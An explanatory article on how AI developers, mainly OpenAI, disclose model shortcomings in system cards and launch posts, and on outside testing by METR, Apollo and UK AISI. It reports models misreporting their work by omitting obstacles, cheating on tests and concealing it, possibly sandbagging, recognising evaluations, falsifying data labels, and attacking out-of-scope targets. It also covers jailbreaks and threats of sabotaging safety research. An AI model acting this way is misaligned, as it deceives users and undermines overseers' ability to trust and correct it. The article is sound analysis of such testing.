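# How AI developers disclose and account for shortcomings at model launch

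## What does it mean to disclose and account for a model's shortcomings?

AI developers usually know of some faults in a model when they release it, and learn of others once people start using it. Disclosing a shortcoming means making it public. Accounting for it also means explaining what happened, why, who decided and what will change. Developers often do some of both in a single statement, so readers can easily mistake an admission for an explanation.

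On 18 November 2026, OpenAI launched two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some early testers, who had tried the models in ordinary work before release, complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too early and confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements, but it acknowledged that the user experience could still be better. It therefore admitted a shortcoming and offered a partial explanation. How good that explanation is depends on which version of the models the testers had and what OpenAI changed afterwards.

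### How a launch proceeds

A launch is the release of a model, or of an update to one, to users outside the developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps before a launch in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model trained on a large body of data and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. Teams often try many small adjustments separately before merging them into one candidate, so they first test the combination fairly late. Each version saved during this process is called a checkpoint.

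OpenAI then tests the model internally. Automated evaluations measure mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Staff experts also try the model manually, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations check for dangerous answers, and people inside and outside the company also red-team the most capable models, meaning they deliberately try to make them misbehave. Finally, OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those for the current model (an A/B test). These members of the public use the model before its launch, generally without the documents that accompany a launch.

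Developers can release a model despite some bad test results. In the spring of 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It then promised to treat such behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch too. This matters for disclosure because a developer can knowingly release a model with a fault it has measured, without breaking its own rules.

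In external testing, a developer invites outsiders to test its model. How much access they get varies a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then signed agreements with four independent evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

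Someone then has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation for the gravest risks. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Release is often gradual. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes between research in sealed-off computer environments, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. External deployment can also happen in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first and ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days.

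Models also change after launch. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it came to ChatGPT, each of which involved new training but kept the same name. Every such update is also a launch, and a report on the original model may no longer accurately describe the one people are using.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

Reports on OpenAI's models often use two ratings, High and Critical, from the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy it published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The framework concerns severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI summarizes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. The 2025 version sets separate thresholds for each of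 three areas.

| Area | High: the model can... | Critical: the model can... |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, carry out the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automate entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
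| AI self-improvement | help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High rating requires OpenAI to secure the model during development and to have sufficient safeguards against misuse in biology or cybersecurity before deploying it. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

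Those rules began to matter in practice in 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still rated those models High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity (InfoQ, 2026). Both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated High in self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Judging these releases against the framework therefore requires knowing which version applied and what OpenAI had by then specified as a Critical standard.

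A high rating describes what a model can do, and a very capable model may behave well, so the rating is not in itself a shortcoming. A wrong rating would be one, as would safeguards that fail. Many other faults fall well below the thresholds. A chatbot that encourages a user's bad decisions can do real damage without threatening thousands of lives. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the risks its framework tracks.

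### Four kinds of shortcoming

The most familiar kind of shortcoming is a fault in the model's behaviour. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger.

A gap in testing is different because the model may be fine, but there is no good reason to believe so. Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to expand on the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. In the amendment, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

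Rollouts can fail too, when people lose access, services go down or a product they rely on disappears. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the "messy" launch of that same model after many paying subscribers could not use it. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI began with enterprise customers of its cybersecurity platform and offered the others usage resets as compensation. The delay was partly a precaution. InternetUA's *Сем Альтман визнав проблеми із запуском GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening the model's protections, and staged the release, because the model was rated Critical. A slow rollout is therefore not always careless, and the failure here lay more in what subscribers had been led to expect.

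A disclosure failure occurs when a report is missing, late or misleading. The GPT-4o update was a failure of disclosure as well as behaviour, because OpenAI did not announce it proactively and later conceded that its release notes had too little information about the changes. One launch can easily produce several kinds of shortcoming, and fixing the model does not correct what the developer has disclosed about it.

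### Where developers admit them

The launch post is the announcement that most users see, and it is meant to present the model. In its post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model its most aligned and cites a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. The figure may well be right, but the caution in the amended system card applies to exactly this sort of result.

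A system card is the developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, normally published at launch. It grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a 2018 preprint and presented at a conference in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short, readable documents that explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from the whole product, including its data, filters and interface, and not just the model. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their leading models. Google mostly uses the term model card, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose.

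These documents have no common form. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. The leading developers also chose different things to report. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and sustainability, xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, Meta's for Llama 4 focused on environmental footprint and fine-tuning, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 discussed reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how training scores it). If one developer's card reports a fault and another's does not, a reader therefore cannot conclude that the second model lacks it.

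Addenda and change logs are supposed to keep a card current, but Mamirov and colleagues found that documentation often isn't updated when models change. OpenAI at least has a routine for updates. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, it promised an updated version at general release, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for individual updates, including one dated 29 October 2026. A change log also shows readers that a developer changed its claims, and when, which they could otherwise discover only if they had kept the old copy.

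Developers use the remaining places after something has gone wrong. Executives' posts, such as an apology on social media, tend to be quick and short. A post-mortem, such as OpenAI's 2025 article on sycophancy, is a longer published explanation of a failure. An incident report covers a particular event, which need not involve a launch, since a model can do harm during training or testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, lists investigating misalignment incidents as one of the practices that should support the continued training of the company's most advanced models.

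### What a full account contains

None of these formats guarantees an account. A system card can disclose that a new model does worse than its predecessor on some measure (a regression) and offer no cause, while a short post by an executive might name both the cause and the person responsible. The content has to decide the matter. A full account contains seven things:

1. What happened and when, including the first sign of trouble and the developer's response.
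2. How many people the shortcoming affected, at least as an estimate.
3. The cause, or the developer's best hypothesis, marked as a hypothesis.
4. What the developer knew before launch, and which people or teams knew it.
5. Who decided to go ahead.
6. The remedy, and the date by which it is or will be in place.
7. A check by someone outside the company who has seen the evidence.

This yardstick is original to this reference and doesn't come from any statute, industry standard or company policy. What it requires should depend on how serious the problem is. A break-in at another company plainly calls for an outside investigator, while a few days' wait for a new model hardly does. A developer may also have a good reason to leave an item out, for example because a security flaw is still open or nobody has found the cause yet, but it can then give that reason.

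Altman's apology shows that a developer can disclose a shortcoming without fully accounting for it. The coverage includes an admission, a reason for the staged release and some compensation. But InternetUA's article does not include the number of people affected, and both outlets report that OpenAI at first set no firm date for wider access.

Whether anyone knew about a fault before launch and who decided to release the model are probably the most uncomfortable items to publish, but they help show what needs to change. If no tester noticed the fault, the developer needs better tests, but if testers noticed it and managers released the model anyway, better tests will not help much and the company needs to change how it makes decisions. OpenAI should have the material for both items for the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, since it commits in that document to recording the reports that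 reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasoning.

The access that OpenAI has agreed to give its four evaluators suggests that outside checks are feasible too. Their value to the public also depends on whether the evaluator may choose what to examine and report what it finds. Goodfire, one of the four, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.

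## What do system cards admit on launch day?

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the same date for the launch, though some other coverage puts it a day later. The card's overview reports several ways in which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do worse than earlier models. Both are more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from September, to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work. Both also showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, thezvi, quotes these admissions and credits OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly.

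OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens instead with better slides, cleaner code and lower prices. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A model can finish more tasks and still be less frank about the ones it doesn't finish, and anyone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised needs to know both.

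### What OpenAI admitted about GPT-6.2

According to the overview, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly in agentic work. The exception was the omission of obstacles. In late September, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave as one reason how the model communicated to users about the work it had done. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released a model that does worse than GPT-6 Astra on what sounds like a similar problem.

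This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its bar. GPT-6.1 Astra also had trouble staying within its scope and authorisation, and GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better than the withheld model in both respects. But the overview compares the new models' alignment with GPT-6 Astra's, so readers can't tell from it how the new models compare with the one OpenAI withheld.

OpenAI responded to the weaker jailbreak resistance by adjusting which high-risk requests both models refuse. Mowshowitz considers this a partial remedy. In his earlier review *GPT 5.5*, he had noted a slight regression in jailbreak resistance compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-6 Astra then did much better than its predecessors. Resistance evidently goes up and down between releases, so the newest model isn't necessarily the hardest to trick.

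A stricter boundary can also block legitimate requests. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that stricter cyber safeguards on the new models may affect some vulnerability research and security testing. The following week, OpenAI released a separate version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chat. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version resisted jailbreaks better but made slightly more unnecessary refusals in tests with difficult prompts. The two changes could well be connected, but this version differs from the two models of 17 November, so its results don't show how much the adjustment to those models affected legitimate requests.

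The admission about evaluation awareness weakens the card's reassuring results, including the finding that the new models are about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good score is poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a new model that only matches the old score is probably less well aligned than its predecessor.

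OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* provides some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. It describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", meaning that they reason about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well just for the test. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the test could still rank models on respecting warnings even though its rates were inaccurate. It's unclear whether the same holds for honest reporting, particularly since OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap between test and production behaviour depends partly on what a model infers about the test's purpose.

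Even a lower score on a test of dangerous capabilities can be worrying. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High threshold, but that there was small net progress on the tests for Critical, and that outside evaluators got mixed results. His best guess is that Astra detected that it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. An ordinary regression would also explain the lower scores, but only that explanation would mean the model is less dangerous than before. OpenAI kept the rating at High and began preparing for a Critical one by developing four scenarios for closer analysis. Mowshowitz wishes OpenAI had been more curious about why scores fell.

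### The first release rated High for self-improvement

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for openly giving GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, an uncomfortable claim for a company to make about its own product. GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of the rating.

The card describes five tests, in two stages. In the first stage, a model has to find out why OpenAI research experiments failed, using their code and logs, and to write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version. In the second, it has to speed up the training of a small language model from scratch, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing power, and build machine learning models whose predictions OpenAI scores on unseen data. Mowshowitz saw a huge jump in results on the training speed test. He doesn't think the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but he finds them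 good enough when combined with experience from internal use, which readers of the card mostly lack.

OpenAI also says that such a model, if it helps to build its successors, could alter evaluation code or results, generate unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. These contributions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but could compromise the safety measures for later models if they passed automated checks and human review.

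This threat includes misleading accounts of experiments, so it overlaps with the more mundane finding about omitted obstacles. A model that doesn't mention a problem with its coding work isn't necessarily sabotaging anything, and the omission may only be a bad habit from training, but a researcher who relies on its reports can draw the wrong conclusion either way. OpenAI has released a model that it considers substantially more useful for AI research but that is somewhat less reliable than its predecessor in reporting what went wrong. The card contains both facts, but a reader who considers the ratings and the alignment results separately could easily miss the connection. In response to the wider threat, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and evaluation.

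Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI also edited the passage on self-improvement on launch day, in his paraphrase from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He thought the two versions were close enough. That seems right for the rating, which the edit didn't affect. But expecting a development is different from being unable to rule it out, so people who read the card a few hours apart got different forecasts. It would help if OpenAI kept both wordings in its change log whenever it revised a forecast.

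### How to read a failure rate

OpenAI's card has a separate section, called Blocker Deception, on models' failure to report obstacles. *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from completing a task. For example, a coding agent might repair a program but be unable to run the final checks because a service it needs is down. If it reports only that the repair is complete, every sentence of its report might be true, but the user will probably assume that the checks passed.

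A test like this measures how often a model leaves out an obstacle, and the same result can be described in several ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model omits the obstacle in 20 of 100 test tasks and its predecessor does so in 10. The new model is twice as likely to omit the obstacle. Its omission rate is 10 percentage points higher, which means ten more misleading reports for every hundred tasks of this kind. A critic would naturally say the rate had doubled, while a defender might point out that the new model still reports the obstacle 80% of the time.

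The number of tasks also matters. With 100 tasks per model, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 10 points either way, so the true gap could be close to zero or close to 20 points. With 1,000 tasks per model, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Two decimal places make a percentage look precise regardless of how many tasks it is based on.

Neither the ratio nor the difference gives the rate in ordinary use. The denominator in the example consists only of tasks with an obstacle, and most everyday tasks may not have one. A rough conversion would be:

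*share of all tasks with an omission = share of tasks with an obstacle × share of those in which the model omits it*

If one everyday task in 20 had such an obstacle, the new model would mislead its user in 1% of all tasks and its predecessor in 0.5%. The new model would still mislead its user twice as often, but the difference would be half a percentage point instead of 10 points. For someone who gives the model only very hard tasks, obstacles would be more common and the difference larger.

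Even this conversion assumes that a model omits obstacles equally often in tests and in real work. OpenAI gives reasons to doubt that. It designs such tests to elicit misbehaviour it already knows about, which could make the rate too high. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual. Real tasks may also be longer than those in tests, and their obstacles subtler. OpenAI tries to approximate ordinary use more closely by having different models continue de-identified production conversations from the same point. This method covers a much wider range of tasks. For agentic work, however, another language model simulates the tools' responses, and the tested model can sometimes notice inconsistencies that reveal the test.

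One result in the GPT-6 Astra card looks modest as a difference but large as a ratio. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection, in which third-party text contains instructions meant to hijack the model, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, or about 3.6 percentage points. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a reduction by a factor of about 18.

The remaining 0.21% also matters more to some users than to others. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. This isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards, but a failure rate that looks negligible per attempt may still matter a lot for a model that reads web pages all day. OpenAI accounts for repetition in one of its jailbreak tests, which the model passes only if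 it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

### What makes an admission informative

An admission is most useful when it includes a baseline, a denominator, the version tested and what the developer did about the fault. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes much of this, though getting the details takes some reading.

OpenAI acknowledges that one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra puts older models at a disadvantage. The test used a fixed set of prompts written by other models, which OpenAI had instructed to break *earlier* GPT models, so GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI hadn't used in training. This guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. Astra also improved on earlier models in a test with repeated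 attacks, which is probably a fairer comparison because the attackers adapt to each model's answers. The improvement therefore looks real, but the fixed prompts may exaggerate it.

The choice of baseline also affects who can use the result. In the launch post, OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which the new model replaces for everyday work. In the card's overview, it compares both new models' alignment with GPT-6 Astra's. Someone moving from GPT-6.1 Sol would presumably want to know whether the new model hides obstacles more often than the old one, which requires comparing those two directly.

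A score's meaning also depends on whether the developer's safeguards were on during the test. OpenAI runs some tests without them, to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough, and others with them.

| Test in the GPT-6 Astra card | Safeguards | Why the score isn't an everyday rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests based on production conversations | Off | OpenAI chose cases in which existing models did not yet respond ideally |
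| Fixed jailbreak prompts | Off | Attackers wrote them to defeat earlier models |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Off | The attacker adapts and can try many times |
| Responses to users under 18 | Protections for minors on | OpenAI chose difficult and rare cases |

A bad score on a test run without safeguards can overstate the danger to users, and a good score with safeguards doesn't show that the model itself is safe. OpenAI has monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings since the Hugging Face break-in, so the complete product differs considerably from the bare model in the jailbreak tests.

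In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most usage happens there. It runs capability assessments at the highest setting, to find the model's upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the safety and capability scores describe the model under different settings, and a customer who uses the highest setting can't assume that the safety scores apply.

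Older models can also change after launch, which complicates comparisons. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its values for previously launched models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launches. A figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from its original card may therefore not be comparable with a figure for GPT-6 Astra from the new one. OpenAI advises against directly comparing scores from old cards with new ones in any case, because it also changes its policies, datasets and graders.

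Launch-day figures can also be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also updated some of its alignment tests and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Earlier that month, it had removed a plot from the section on metagaming to reduce confusion and added examples of the model's reasoning. To its credit, OpenAI recorded all these changes in the change log. Still, anyone who relied on the launch-day health scores would have had to check the card again to learn of the error.

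Readers who saw only a summary may miss a qualification. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate post for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, makes seven points about the model's safety, most of them about improvements or new protections. The clear regression is that OpenAI can monitor GPT-6 Astra less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reported a further decline in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The post is nearly identical to the overview in the system card, but the card's point on better alignment now includes a sentence about how evaluation awareness limits the results. OpenAI probably added that sentence when it amended the alignment section on 9 September, and the post still makes the claim without it.

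Readers can act most directly on details of what a developer did about a fault, but "we fixed it" isn't enough. The most useful account would give a score before the change, a score after it and some measure of what the change made worse, such as unnecessary refusals. GPT-5.5 seemed to pretend to be human and to give overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI at least offered a possible explanation, that its measurement had produced more false alarms for one model than for the other, and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replies in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate should assume the worst case until it has done so. This rule is demanding but reasonable for a developer that is about to release the model anyway. Otherwise, the developer could explain away any bad result by blaming a flaw in the test that it never confirms.

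### Comparing one developer's card with another's

Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.5 card stingy after reading Anthropic's much longer cards for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, and he doubted that its tests would have caught new alignment problems. In his review *GPT-5.6*, he again found that the card lacked the detailed work on alignment and model welfare (the possible interests of the model itself) that he would expect from Anthropic. He still found enough in it to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol lied and was too willing to override users' restrictions. A short card can contain important admissions, but it gives readers less information for judging how serious they are.

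OpenAI's cards have since become substantial documents. In the launch-day version of the GPT-6 Astra card, the chapter on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts on page 71. Before that, the overview takes up about two pages, alignment about 23 and monitorability about 28. Hallucinations, probably the fault ordinary users are most likely to encounter, get about one page. These proportions make sense for a company that had just released its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity, but they also show why a card's length is a poor measure of its candour, since what matters to a given reader may be in the shortest chapter.

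Comparing the faults themselves is harder. Mamirov and colleagues found that Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic emphasise different subjects in their documentation. A developer that tests for more kinds of misbehaviour will tend to have more to report, so counting admissions would make the companies that test most thoroughly look worse. Mowshowitz suggests that every laboratory should run all the tests that any of them runs, which would broaden testing and provide a common baseline. This would be expensive, and models might also recognise a widely shared test more easily.

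Developers compare their products with those of rivals on capability and price. In the GPT-6.2 launch post, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. But its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares the model only with OpenAI's own earlier models. A customer choosing between two companies can therefore find out which model does better on a professional exam much more easily than which one is more likely to hide that it got stuck.

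## How do invited outside testers find problems before a launch?

A developer's own tests can miss a fault that an outsider finds with a slightly different test. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a 0% rate on a test of whether the model attacks targets outside its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built its own test of similar misbehaviour. In that test, according to OpenAI's system card, the model took malicious actions against out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs. A reader of the launch post alone could easily have thought that OpenAI had solved the problem.

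### Who the testers are and what they get

UK AISI tests models for several kinds of risk, including hacking ability and sabotage of safety research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has worked with OpenAI on the security of AI agents. Government testing isn't always tied to one launch. In May 2025, UK AISI began trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, under an arrangement meant to continue across releases.

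Private research organisations also test models for broad risks. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research looks for strategic deception. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, while SecureBio and Sequitur Research specialise in biology. Developers also invite early testers, including customers, writers and programmers.

Their access differs a lot, even at one developer.

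| Tester | Access | Time | Where the findings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol with its full reasoning; for attacks on safeguards, also OpenAI's exact policy wording and live labels from its filters | Several rounds on the safeguards of GPT-5.6; a limited period on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cards and the institute's own blog |
| METR | The final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, with raw reasoning | Not disclosed | METR's own report, after OpenAI's approval, and a summary in the card |
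| Apollo Research | A near-final GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning | OpenAI's card |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | A copy of the GPT-5.6 product, plus the safety monitor's reasoning and live labels | More than a month | OpenAI's card |
| Early testers of GPT-6.2 | The models, for ordinary work | At least several days in one case | Their own posts and reviews |

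"Railfree" presumably refers to a version with fewer built-in refusals, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. SecureBio also tested a railfree GPT-5.6 Sol and two pre-release checkpoints with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio published its full assessment and a summary, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

It's often unclear who pays for outside testing. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, but METR doesn't disclose in its report whether it was paid, and OpenAI calls Irregular a testing partner, which could mean a paid contractor or an unpaid collaborator. This matters because a tester that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy.

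Deep access can make a test much more productive. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, in every round of its cybersecurity testing, and often developed them within hours. Real attackers would probably need longer because they wouldn't see the filters' labels, as UK AISI could. But attackers will have months, and this access helps make up for a tester having only a few weeks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

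### From the invitation to a paragraph in the system card

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report (METR, 2026). Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and not try to change its conclusions. METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions or its tone.

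OpenAI gave METR access to the two versions of the model and to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire. It also shared other benchmark scores and reports of incidents inside the company, which proved very important.

METR then ran its standard test of software skills. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes this as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how consistently the model completes each task and estimates its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

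The model cheated too often for this to work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

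| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The standard method probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

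METR still had to judge the risk, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's benchmark scores, which partly replaced an independent measurement that had failed. The conclusion seems reasonable to me only in the weak sense that nothing in METR's data contradicts it.

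METR published its report on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's system card of 9 July fairly presents METR's conclusions in one paragraph, which OpenAI labels as its own summary. The paragraph includes the unusually high rate of cheating, METR's doubts about the measurement and its judgement on automated research. It leaves out all three time horizons, the terms of the review and the model's concealment of misbehaviour, which METR noted from its own observations and OpenAI's incident reports. OpenAI adds that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. That is plausible, but persistence doesn't so easily explain the concealment.

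In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since METR warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. The difference is a good reason not to treat any single cheating rate as a fixed property of the model.

### What Apollo and UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

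Apollo placed GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. In one, the model assisted with research on the welfare of AI models, and Apollo checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because even with only 100 runs, Sol's true rate in this test was very probably above 25%.

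Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra falsified nothing in any of them. However, when asked follow-up questions after the ordinary runs, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

Despite this apparently enormous improvement, Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the three-day window and Astra's awareness of being evaluated. At the second-highest reasoning setting in Apollo's comparison, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 50.6%. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for the comparison as a compromise, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

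UK AISI's test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. Nobody asked Astra to attack anything outside the challenges.

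Astra misbehaved in 12% of runs (the 60 of 499 from the card) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 0.4% (2 of 500) when they explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions help a lot, although people who set tasks for an agent can't anticipate every restriction. In a subset of runs likely to produce the behaviour, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, so it wasn't simply unaware of the limits. It often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

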